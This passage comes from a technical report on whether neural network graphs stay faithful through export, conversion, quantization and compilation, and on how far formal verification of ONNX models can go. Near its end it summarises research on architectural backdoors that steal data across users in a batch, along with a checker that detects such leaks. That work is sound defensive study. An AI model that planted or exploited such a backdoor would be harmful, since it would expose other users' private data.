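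Tracing also fixes whether a model runs in training or evaluation mode. Some networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and does nothing afterwards. The forum post *Is JIT tracing modules containing dropout or batch normalization submodules a bad idea?* quotes PyTorch's statement that such operations always behave as they did during tracing. A model traced in training mode therefore keeps setting randomly chosen values to zero after export.

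PyTorch's older ONNX exporter also ran the model once, so it had the same problems. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) describes the newer exporter, which starts from torch.export, so the developer has to put both branches into the graph, as explained earlier.

If torch.export fails, PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter tries weaker methods. One of them, draft_export, gives up some guarantees for operations that depend on the data, and warns the developer when it encounters such an operation. The last resort is tracing, which PyTorch's documentation calls the most unsound strategy. An inspector who receives an ONNX file should ask which method produced it and whether the exporter printed any warnings.

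### How often conversion goes wrong

Jajal and colleagues surveyed 92 engineers who use Hugging Face, about 42% of whom used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 had run into some, most often crashes and differences in performance between the original and converted models.

The researchers then analysed 200 resolved bug reports, half about the PyTorch converter and half about the TensorFlow one. They traced 148 of the failures (74%) to node conversion and 19 to optimisation. In 112 cases the converter crashed. In 65 (33%), it produced a semantically incorrect model, which follows the format's rules but computes the wrong function. Common causes were mistakes with number types and errors in the converter's algorithms.

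The 33% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often conversions go wrong. It may also understate the share of silent errors, because wrong answers are easier to miss than crashes. To estimate how often errors happen, Jajal and colleagues converted models themselves and counted any difference in output above 0.0000001 as a mismatch. They found 20 mismatches among real models from Hugging Face (about 1%) and 320 among 3,544 randomly generated models (9%).

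The mismatched random models used almost the same operators as the correct ones, but 312 of the 320 contained a sequence of operators that no correct model had. The converters' own test suites contained very few of these sequences. A well-known architecture is therefore probably safer to convert than a new design, although the researchers ran the real models only on sample inputs supplied by the models' owners. The bug reports date from 2023 or earlier and involve older converters, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

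### Compilers and runtimes

After export, a compiler or runtime usually rewrites the graph again for speed, which can introduce more errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs that made PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, return wrong results without an error message. It attributes 23 of them to graph construction, 44 to operator translation and 39 to memory handling.

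One of these bugs affected a model that returned the next number from a stored list each time a program called it. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 instead of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, because the compiler reused an old graph without noticing that the model's internal counter had changed. The first four answers were right, so a tester who ran the model once would have missed the bug. Li and colleagues report that five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark. They found 23 new bugs with their own tool, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed.

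Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, tested the compilers ONNX Runtime and TVM. Their tool, OATest, takes small patterns from developers' tests for each optimisation and inserts them into other graphs. In two weeks on each compiler, it found 56 previously unknown bugs, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers have confirmed 42, of which 36 caused crashes and six caused inconsistent results. Three of those six were in ONNX Runtime. The tool ignored output differences of less than 0.001.

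Another approach is to add something to a model that should have no effect. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) does this with −(a + b)², which is never positive, so ReLU always turns it into zero. The method multiplies the output of some extra layers by this zero and adds the product to the original calculation. If the model's output changes, the software has a bug. Using this and three similar methods, the researchers found 31 new bugs in PyTorch, ONNX and the framework MindSpore. Developers confirmed 27 of them. Some of the 31 only wasted memory or time.

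These researchers were all looking for faults, often with unusual graphs or inputs, so their counts do not show how likely an ordinary model is to be affected. Crashes matter less to an inspector than silent errors, because a model that fails to compile never reaches a user.

### Five models and four converters

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured how much ordinary models change when the converters work as documented. Rane used ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT to convert four image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ResNet 50 and DeiT) and DistilBERT, a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Rane compared each converted model's top answer with the PyTorch original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Rane wrote down the main claims and thresholds before the main runs.

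All 34 strict 32-bit conversions gave the same answer as the original on every input, and no raw score differed by more than 0.0045. Running the original in larger batches or on a different kind of processor changed no answers, so any changes after quantization were unlikely to be random noise.

A conversion that appears to use 32-bit precision can use less. By default, TensorRT allows TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits in memory but rounds numbers more coarsely during multiplication. This default changed nine of MobileNetV3's 7,854 answers.

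Rane's 8-bit conversions changed far more. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so a converter has to choose a range for each tensor. In the static recipes, it does this by running a few hundred sample inputs through the model and recording how large the numbers get, a step called calibration. If the values in h3 lie between 0 and 5.1 during calibration, the values the model can store will be 0.02 apart, and it will store a later 6 as 5.1. If h3 reaches 7.65 with another set of samples, the storable values will be 0.03 apart, so the model can represent 6 but stores 1 as 0.99.

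ONNX Runtime's 8-bit recipe changed 4.07% of ResNet 50's answers while accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. ExecuTorch and LiteRT changed about 2.5% each, with accuracy losses of less than half a point. When Rane rebuilt the ONNX Runtime version with a different set of 256 calibration images, the two 8-bit versions disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. So an inspector who knows only that a model is "8-bit ONNX" can't tell exactly how it will behave.

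The 8-bit recipes lowered accuracy on MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet by about 3 to 84 points, a drop that any developer who measured accuracy would notice. TensorRT's version of EfficientNet changed 98% of the answers. Rane didn't tune the documented recipes, so they may be worse than what a careful engineer would use.

### How accuracy hides changes

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so it doesn't change when a conversion fixes one error and introduces another. The 8-bit ResNet 50 from ONNX Runtime fixed 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones:

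```
change in accuracy           = (102 − 114) / 7,854 = −0.15%
answers that became right
or wrong                     = (102 + 114) / 7,854 =  2.75%
```

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), a paper on quantizing models that handle both images and text, makes the same distinction between the sum and the difference. Rane's 4.07% is higher than 2.75% because it also counts about 100 images for which the model changed from one wrong answer to another.

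Most of the images whose top label changed had a small margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities. For one image, the original ResNet 50 gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, while LiteRT's 8-bit version gave cocker spaniel 0.16 and golden retriever 0.12. Rane had predicted that small margins would identify the changed inputs for every 8-bit recipe.

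Rane tested this by measuring how often a randomly chosen image whose answer changed had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen image whose answer stayed the same. Guessing would score 0.5, and the prediction required at least 0.85 for every recipe. ResNet 50 scored between 0.90 and 0.97, but the prediction failed because some recipes scored as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet. A recipe that changes most of a model's answers will also change confident ones, so the margin is a useful guide only if the conversion has kept the model's accuracy.

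### A test with 200 borderline inputs

Inputs with small margins also provide a test that takes little compute. Before any conversion, Rane took 2,000 inputs from the training data and selected the 200 with the smallest margins in the original model. The test flags any conversion that changes the answer to at least one of these 200. It flagged all 40 image-model conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test set, and all six such conversions of the text model. It didn't flag any of the 32-bit conversions that had preserved every answer.

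Two hundred random inputs did nearly as well as borderline ones on the image models, flagging 95% of those conversions, but they flagged only 67% on the text model. Borderline inputs mainly help by making more answers change. LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet 50 changed 51 of the 200 borderline answers and 10 of the 200 random ones.

An auditor could ask a developer to run this test, because it needs only the two models and some typical inputs, not the correct answers for those inputs. But it can miss faults that don't depend on small margins. For example, if tracing has dropped a branch that none of the 200 inputs would have taken, the test won't detect the omission. Rane's evidence is also limited to five small models, twenty kinds of image and two sets of calibration data, and the phone software ran on desktop processors.

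### Language models

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) describes a similar experiment on two much larger Cloudflare models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. These models are built on a language model but choose from a fixed list of answers, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. The experiment started from 16-bit versions and ran them in three programs: Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed.

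| Change | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers to llama.cpp, both 16-bit | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Transformers to vLLM, both 16-bit | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 16-bit to 8-bit in llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 16-bit to 8-bit in vLLM (FP8) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 16-bit to 4-bit in llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 16-bit to 4-bit in vLLM (NVFP4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

The researchers had predicted that changing the program would alter at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but it altered fewer. The effects of 4-bit quantization were well above the variation between runs of an identical build, which was at most 0.92%. Unlike Rane's 32-bit conversions, changing the program altered a few decisions even without quantization. One likely reason is that 16-bit numbers leave more room for rounding differences.

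Changes mostly cancelled out in these models too. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the llama.cpp 4-bit version of the bigger model changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 430 went from wrong to right, 436 went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. Most changes again affected uncertain answers, but the vLLM 4-bit version also changed 28 of the 19,233 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

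*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its judgements while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its judgements, so the effect can vary a lot between models.

Models that write long texts may be more sensitive, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, so one early change can alter everything that follows. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which the choice of program alone changed language models' benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

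### Applying findings to the source model

Findings about an exported graph's structure, such as which operators it uses and how they connect, apply to the source model along the execution paths that the exporter captured. If the exporter used torch.export without falling back to a weaker method, the file should include the conditions under which the graph is valid. If it used tracing, the inspector needs the source code to check whether the model has other paths.

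A limit calculated for an exported model needs an allowance for rounding before it can be applied to the source model. Suppose an inspector shows that an exported network's output never exceeds 12, and that the source model's output differs from it by at most 0.001. The source model's output then never exceeds 12.001, which is enough to show that it meets a safety limit of 12.5 but not one of 12. If a conversion changes each raw score by at most 0.0045, it can't change the top answer when the best score leads by more than 0.009, twice that amount. But Rane's 0.0045 is only the largest difference among the inputs tested. Guaranteeing a limit for all inputs requires a proof, which in turn requires exact definitions of the operators.

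Test results carry over in a weaker sense. If a conversion changes a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing no changes in 7,854 random inputs is (1 − p)^7854, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.04%. Rane's result for one 32-bit image model is therefore consistent with up to about 380 changed answers per million similar images. It provides no assurance about inputs an attacker chooses, because they may not resemble the test images.

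An inspector can often apply a quantized model's overall accuracy figure to the original, once someone has measured accuracy for both versions, but not a claim about how the model treats a particular person or image. Even averages for groups can be unreliable. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) finds that answers changed more often where the models were uncertain, and that for some small groups the changes between biased and unbiased answers went mostly in one direction. An auditor checking whether a quantized model treats groups fairly should therefore test the version people will use, and record its number format and calibration data with the result.

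## Is the meaning of a graph defined precisely enough to check claims about it?

ONNX, the format that most verification tools read, defines its operators precisely enough for ordinary engineering but not for strict proof. Its documentation does not specify details such as the order of additions or what happens when a number grows too large. Researchers have written exact definitions for some operators and proved claims about small networks, but such proofs are still far from possible for large language models.

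### Syntax, prose and formal semantics

A syntax is a set of rules that separates well-formed files from malformed ones. One step of the small two-layer network is h2 = Add(h1, b1). ONNX's syntax gives Add two inputs and one output, so a program can reject Add(h1) without a definition of addition.

A prose description of an operator can be too vague to determine the operator's output. Convolution, a basic operation in image models, slides a small set of weights called a filter along the input and takes a weighted sum at each position. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that ONNX's documentation described convolution in one line, which named the input and the filter but didn't explain how to combine them. Mathematics textbooks reverse the filter before applying it, while AI frameworks generally don't. For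 an input of (3, 4) and a filter of (1, 2), the answer is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 without the reversal and 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 with it, and both answers are consistent with the documentation. For details of other operators, including Add, ONNX refers readers to software such as NumPy or PyTorch.

ONNX also has a reference implementation in Python, so an engineer can run a convolution and see that the answer is 11. Each run checks only one input, so proving a claim about every possible input requires a rule that defines the output for all of them.

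A formal semantics defines a rule for each operator and assigns exactly one mathematical function to each well-formed graph. For example, the rule for Add could be that, for two tensors a and b of the same shape, Add(a, b)[i] = a[i] + b[i] at every position i. Applying the operators' rules in order gives the function for the whole graph. A claim such as "the output never exceeds 12" is then a mathematical statement, and a computer can check a proof of it.

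### One graph, several functions

The rule for Add is still incomplete, because it doesn't define the plus sign. Over the real numbers, which mathematicians use, addition is exact. Most models run in 32-bit floating point or something coarser, where the order of the steps can change the answer, as it did in the earlier example of a converter's rewrite. Near 100 million, the numbers that the 32-bit format can represent are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 becomes 10⁸:

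```
(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸  = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0
(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1  = 0 + 1     = 1
```

Suppose a graph has one MatMul node with weights (1, 1, 1), so it adds its three inputs. For the input (10⁸, 1, −10⁸), the exact sum is 1. A program that uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic returns 0 if it adds from left to right, and 1 if it adds the two large numbers first. ONNX doesn't specify the order, so the standard allows both results. Chip makers rely on this freedom to do many additions at once, and on some GPUs the order can vary between runs.

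A proof that is correct over the real numbers can also fail when a computer rounds the results. Over the real numbers, a graph that computes (x + 1) − x always returns 1, so a verifier could easily prove that it never returns 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the graph returns 0 when x is 100,000,000, because x + 1 rounds down to x. It returns 2 when x is 16,777,218, because x + 1 rounds up to x + 2. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard, who used this kind of error to refute claims that verifiers had apparently proved.

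A useful scale for how much a description settles comes from engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the description settles | The sum of (10⁸, 1, −10⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Formulas over ordinary numbers | 1 |
| SL1 | Also the number type, and what happens when a result is out of range | 32-bit, but still 0 or 1 |
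| SL2 | Also the order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | 0, if the order is left to right |
| SL3 | Also which hardware instructions and registers do the work, and how they round | The exact bits that one machine produces |

They place ONNX at about SL0 on this scale, with critical details missing from some operators. It falls short of SL1 because it records number types but not what happens when a result is outside a type's range. For example, an 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 might wrap round to −128 or stay at 127.

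### Taking Add through the SONNX process

In 2024, members of the ONNX community formed a working group to write a safety-related profile, known as SONNX. A profile is a restricted version of a standard, in this case with stricter definitions. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus jointly lead the group, according to the institute's internship advertisement, *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). *Dependable AI*, Critical Software's account of its own work, also lists Thales, ONERA, the French atomic energy commission CEA and the University of Minho as members.

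The public repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which accompanies a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium, shows how the process works for individual operators. It starts with a plain document on each one. The document on Add describes the operator in words, as a formula and through examples, and lists restrictions on its inputs, some from ONNX and some from the SONNX profile. A restriction could, for example, require both tensors to have the same shape. Ordinary ONNX allows Add to stretch a smaller tensor to match a larger one, and the stretching rules are among the details that ONNX leaves to NumPy.

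The next step is a formal specification in Why3, a language and toolset for proving programs correct. The specification has two levels, which for Add look roughly like this:

```
abstract:   for every position i:     c[i] = a[i] + b[i]
concrete:   for k from 0 to n − 1:    c.data[k] ← a.data[k] + b.data[k]
```

The abstract level specifies what the result should be. The concrete level is a program that stores tensors as C does, in flat arrays. A tensor of shape [2, 3] becomes six numbers in memory, with the element in row i and column j at position 3i + j, counting from zero. The developers prove that the concrete program always produces a result that the abstract level allows. They must show, among other things, that the loop fills every position and never reads past the end of an array. Why3 breaks the proof into many small logical statements and passes them to automatic provers such as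 Alt-Ergo or Z3.

Finally, Why3 extracts C code from the concrete program. The repository's scripts compile this code only to confirm that it is well-formed C, so a user has to trust the extraction step and the compiler. Student slides from HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, describe an attempt to remove part of this need for trust. The students used Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to prove again that the extracted C code for two other operators, Where and Clip, is correct. They also connected the two operators by showing that Where's output guarantees satisfy Clip's input requirements. They left the proof of dynamic memory allocation for later.

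Critical Software reports a second paper that extends the method from operators to whole ONNX graphs. The abstract level leaves some choices about execution open. The concrete implementation is deterministic, and the researchers have proved that it conforms to the abstract level. The company suggests using the verified code as an oracle, a slow but trustworthy program whose outputs engineers can compare with those of a fast one.

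SONNX is still unfinished, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that the group has announced no release date. Jenn's talk *SONNX*, given at the DATE conference in 2026, presented what its abstract calls initial results. In *Performance first, trust later?*, a workshop abstract from the same conference, the developers of Aidge, a toolchain for running models on small devices, say they are pioneering the standard's use. There is also much left to specify, since ONNX has 193 operators according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), an article about a verification platform that supports only some of them.

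### What a verification query needs from a format

A verifier needs a claim to check as well as a model. Most verifiers take the model as an ONNX file and the claim as a query in a small language called VNN-LIB. To check that the small network's output never exceeds 12 when both inputs lie between 0 and 2, an inspector asks whether any input breaks the rule:

```
declare-network small
    input   x   float32 [2]
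    output  y   float32 []
assert   0 <= x[0] <= 2
assert   0 <= x[1] <= 2
assert   y > 12
```

The notation here is simplified. Any input that satisfies all the assertions is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the limit of 12 holds.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Users also could not specify whether they meant real numbers or floating point. Each query could refer to only one network, so researchers who wanted to compare two had to merge them into a single ONNX file and verify that, even though nobody would deploy the merged file.

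Roy and colleagues wrote version 2.0 to fix these faults, but a query's meaning depends on the model's meaning, and ONNX has no formal semantics. They couldn't simply write one themselves either, because ONNX keeps changing. Their solution is a "network theory", which lists the minimum that a model format must supply before a query about its models has a definite meaning:

| | The format must supply | In the small network |
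|---|---|---|
| Notation | A set of number types | float32 |
| | A way to write tensors | W1 as the file stores it |
| | A way to write models | The ONNX file |
| | A way to refer to any node's output | The name "h2" |
| | A list of the model's final outputs | y |
| Type rules | Which written numbers belong to which type | 0.5 is a float32 but not a whole-number type |
| | The type and shape of a tensor | W1 is float32 [2,2] |
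| | The types and shapes of a model's inputs and outputs | Two numbers in, one out |
| | The type and shape of any node's output | h2 is float32 [2] |
| | When two models have the same structure | The network and a retrained copy |
| Meaning | The set of values each number type stands for | All 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| | The mathematical tensor that a stored tensor stands for | W1 as a matrix |
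| | The function that gives each node's output | h2 = W1·x + b1, with rounding |
| | The meaning of comparisons and arithmetic | What ">" means in y > 12 |

Each version of ONNX's operator set would have its own network theory, and the verifier would pick the right one using the version number in the model file. When ONNX adds a number type, the theory would have to be updated, but VNN-LIB would not.

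As the table shows, ONNX already supplies most of the notation and types, but nobody has defined the function for each node's output precisely enough across all its operators. VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves that work to others, such as the SONNX group. Roy and colleagues wrote their own part of the standard in Agda, a theorem prover, which rules out contradictions between that part's syntax, types and semantics. This does not prove that any particular verifier is free of bugs.

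Many existing verifiers treat networks as functions over the real numbers and so ignore rounding. Version 2.0 allows this only if the query's author declares the inputs and outputs as "real". An auditor can then see from the query that the result may not hold for the running model.

Queries can now cover several networks and refer to intermediate values in a graph. For example, an inspector could declare that an original model and its quantized version have the same structure, and ask whether any input in a given range makes their outputs differ by more than 0.1. A proof that no such input exists would guarantee that the outputs stay within 0.1 of each other across the whole range, which tests on sample inputs, such as Rane's, cannot do. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, was expected to use version 2.0 in 2026, and the developers of several leading verifiers had agreed to support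 it.

### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by keeping execution, training and verification in one place. Its users write networks in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of every proof. TorchLean defines the meaning of a graph once, and all its tools refer to this definition. The same graph can be interpreted over real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals.

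One of its theorems concerns training, in which frameworks adjust a model's weights using derivatives. These measure how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. Frameworks calculate them by working backwards through the graph, a method called backpropagation. George and colleagues prove that backpropagation gives the true derivative of the function that the graph defines if each operator in the graph has a correct derivative rule. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so the theorem needs extra conditions there. The theorem applies to real numbers, not to the rounded numbers that computers use.

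To account for rounding, they model 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, down to the individual bits. They prove that its basic operations give the exact answer, correctly rounded, as long as no result overflows or is infinite or undefined. They also prove that its interval arithmetic always encloses the true result.

TorchLean's faster calculations still depend on software outside these proofs. No theorem covers Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which are opaque to Lean's proof checker, or the GPU kernels, which are small programs that run operators such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. For each GPU kernel, the developers state which operator it should match and under what conditions, including the order of additions. If they have only tested the match, they record it as an assumption. An auditor would find this record useful, because the same assumptions are undocumented in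 ordinary tools.

George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 problems about recognising handwritten digits, in the style of VNN-COMP. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value at each node, and it proved none of them. It ignores how values are related. If x lies between 0 and 2, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and the method gives (x + 1) − x a range of −1 to 3, although the answer is always 1. TorchLean's versions of methods that keep track of the shared x proved six. An outside program, α-CROWN, proved 13 in about eight seconds, but TorchLean accepts such results only after its own checker has replayed them.

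Even the six checked results are not proofs in the strictest sense, because the checker calculated with Lean's fast built-in numbers and a Python script had first converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into another format. TorchLean removes the gap between the verified graph and the executed one for networks built and run inside it, but an inspector still has to trust an importer for a model built elsewhere.

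### Two aircraft models

Aviation regulators have long required evidence that flight software meets its specification. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a standard for machine learning on aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The draft went out for open consultation in 2025, and engineers still described the work as ongoing in 2026. The draft applies only to functions whose failure would have less serious consequences.

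Under ED-324, data scientists design, train and test a model, and software engineers then implement it on the aircraft's computer. A document called the machine learning model description connects the two phases. It must unambiguously define every operator and the rules for combining operators, and the implementation must preserve the description's semantics. The engineers can then rely on the data scientists' tests and don't need the training framework. The description's role is very close to that of a common representation. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) proposed an extension of the NNEF format for writing such descriptions, but more recent work uses ONNX.

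Valot and colleagues (2025) interpret "preserve" as a limit on how much error the implementation may add. One of their models estimates an aircraft's weight. Its designer allows a maximum error of 1.0 on a scaled measure, and the trained model's maximum error is 0.55, so the implementation may add at most about 0.44. Valot and colleagues repeat this calculation for each requirement and keep the strictest limit, 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the 32-bit version on an aircraft-grade processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. One 16-bit format stayed within the limit, with a difference of 0.003, but another, bfloat16, exceeded it, with a difference of 0.02.

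So a description that barely specifies rounding can be good enough if the requirements allow some difference in results and someone measures that difference. But the engineers measured it only on samples, and they leave a proof for all inputs to future research.

The engineers also found practical problems with ONNX. The programs that turn ONNX graphs into C code support only some operators, so the engineers always had to edit the exported graph before it would work. None of the code generators they considered supported LSTM, the main operator in the weight estimator, which processes measurements in sequence. They had to rebuild that model by hand in SCADE, a tool that avionics companies use to design and generate code. The exporters also hadn't been formally qualified. Qualifying a tool means showing regulators that it is reliable enough for its output to need no separate check.

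In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) require a later version of the estimator to match the trained model in every bit. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on the whole test set. The ninth failed because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions, which calculate a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. For example, on a computer that keeps two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0 with separate steps, because 1.21 is rounded to 1.2 before the subtraction, but 0.01 with the fused instruction. The ninth combination also matched after the engineers switched on the compiler's strict mode. An ONNX file has no field for specifying whether to use fused or separate steps.

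The engineers use ONNX to hand the model from the data scientists to the software team, but they don't put the file on the helicopter. They consider ONNX and similar formats too complex, not properly standardised and unsuitable for long-term support, so a short script copies the weights into plain arrays. A person then reviews the SCADE design against the ONNX graph. The engineers also changed some operators, because ReLU has no upper limit and its output could overflow. They replaced it with a function that keeps values between 0 and 1, which may require further training. They then used interval bound propagation to show that the values inside the modified network stay within range.

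They doubt that SONNX would have helped much. They think few people outside safety engineering would adopt it, and that rigidly defined operator algorithms would prevent hardware-specific optimisation and slow the software down. The criticism carries some weight because Valot also co-wrote the SONNX group's 2026 paper. A profile that fixed the order of every addition would rule out many fast implementations. But if engineers use the verified code only as an oracle, they can keep their fast version and show that its results stay within a stated margin of the oracle's, much as the 2025 paper does.

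### How large a network can be

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification, ACAS Xu, also comes from aviation. It consists of small networks that take five measurements of another aircraft's position and movement and choose one of five pieces of advice. Its designers wrote properties for the networks, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers can prove claims like this for every input in the stated range.

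Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, but it is too large to check by brute force. Every ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Within one pattern, the network is a linear formula. Verifiers avoid checking most patterns by calculating bounds that show many ReLUs can only be in one state, then splitting the problem into cases for the remaining ReLUs.

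VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which is related to the one in the TorchLean experiment but more powerful, had the highest overall score each year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and verifiers have proved some properties of it. These proofs cover only small changes to particular images, so they don't establish that the classifier is reliable in general.

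The 27-billion-weight model in Blagojevich and Sunderland's experiment is about 200 times as large as VGG-16, and the largest language models are larger still. Besides size, attention is an obstacle because it multiplies values that both depend on the input, which makes bounds looser than multiplying by fixed weights does. A language model also runs its whole graph again for every piece of text it adds. The property to prove is hard to specify too. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can define the set of realistic inputs mathematically, so verifiers usually check small regions around known examples. Slight changes in brightness give a natural small region around a photograph, but sentences have no obvious equivalent, and there is no formula for a claim such as "the model never gives dangerous advice".

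Writing the semantics itself is a much smaller task, because it needs only one rule per operator, however many weights the model has. A language model with 80 layers mostly repeats the same few operators 80 times. TorchLean already defines attention by a formula, and its developers use theorems to relate that formula to FlashAttention, a faster version that fuses several steps. An inspector could use such results to show that two language-model graphs compute the same function over the real numbers, even though nobody can yet prove much about the text either one will produce.

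## What can an inspector find by reading the graph and its file?

Without running a model, an inspector with its ONNX file can list every operator, calculate the model's size and how much computation it takes to run, and sometimes prove that one user's data can't affect another user's answer. The inspector can't tell from the graph how much computation went into training, and can learn little about what the weights make the model do. Files in some other formats are dangerous even to open, and the scanners that check them make many mistakes.

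### Taking an inventory

For the small two-layer network, an inventory would list one input, one output, four nodes, three initializers with eight weights in total, and the default operator set. It would also record that there are no inner graphs, custom operators or separate data files. The inspector can then ask about anything that doesn't fit the model's stated purpose, such as a second input called "mode" on a classifier that should need only one photograph.

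A program can collect this information quickly. *ModTrans* (Lyu, 2026) describes a tool that reads ONNX files to prepare training simulations. In about 0.8 seconds, the tool listed the weights in each layer of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. One layer holds 102,760,448 of them, or 74%.

Custom operators are easy to find because each node includes the domain its operator comes from, but the search also has to cover the inner graphs of If and Loop nodes. Like If, the Where operator selects between alternatives, taking each number from one of two tensors depending on the values in a third. Language models routinely use Where to ignore padding, so an inspector who finds a Where node has to trace what controls it before drawing any conclusion.

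### Size and running cost

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the width is how many numbers represent each token between layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and is four times as wide in the middle. For a width of 4,096:

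```
attention:     4 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096          =  4 × 4,096²
feed-forward:  4,096 × 16,384 and 16,384 × 4,096    =  8 × 4,096²
total:         12 × 4,096²                          =  201,326,592 weights
```

This count leaves out a few thousand weights outside the large matrices. The layer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so it needs about 403 million operations per token. Excluding the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, a model with 32 such layers has 6.4 billion weights and needs 12.9 billion operations per token. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 12.9 gigabytes.

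Attention also compares each token with earlier ones, which takes about 4 × n × 4,096 operations per layer for n earlier tokens. With 4,096 earlier tokens, this adds 67 million operations per layer, an increase of one sixth. In the graph, these comparisons are MatMul nodes that have no weights as inputs. Many recent models use layers that differ from the standard one, so an inspector should count the matrices in the file rather than rely on the formula.

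Training compute is the total number of operations a developer spent on training. For each token in training, the framework runs the model forwards and then works backwards to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs about two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, one to find how the weights should change and one to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. That makes about six operations per weight per token:

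```
1 trillion tokens:    6 × 6.44 billion × 1 trillion   = 3.9 × 10²²
15 trillion tokens:   6 × 6.44 billion × 15 trillion  = 5.8 × 10²³
```

Two developers could train the same design on different amounts of text and export graphs with the same nodes and tensor shapes. A regulator whose rules depend on training compute would therefore need the developer's records as well as the graph.

### Tracing users' data through the graph

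Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to make better use of the hardware. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks ONNX graphs for this property.

The checker gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through the graph. For each value in a tensor, it records the smallest and largest labels that could have influenced it. If both are 3, the value depends only on user 3's input. If an addition combines values from users 3 and 7, the result carries both labels, and the checker reports a leak if that result reaches an output. The weights get a neutral label because they don't come from any user.

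Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face and proved that 361 were free of leaks. Another 269 leaked, apparently by accident, through an operator that converts numbers to 8 bits. The operator sets one range for the whole batch, so an unusually large value from one user makes it round everyone else's numbers more coarsely. The researchers think this leak could be hard to exploit.

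The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files, often because the tensor sizes weren't fixed or it had no rule for one of the operators. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so whoever runs a model that accepts several would have to repeat the check for each.

### Comparing two graphs

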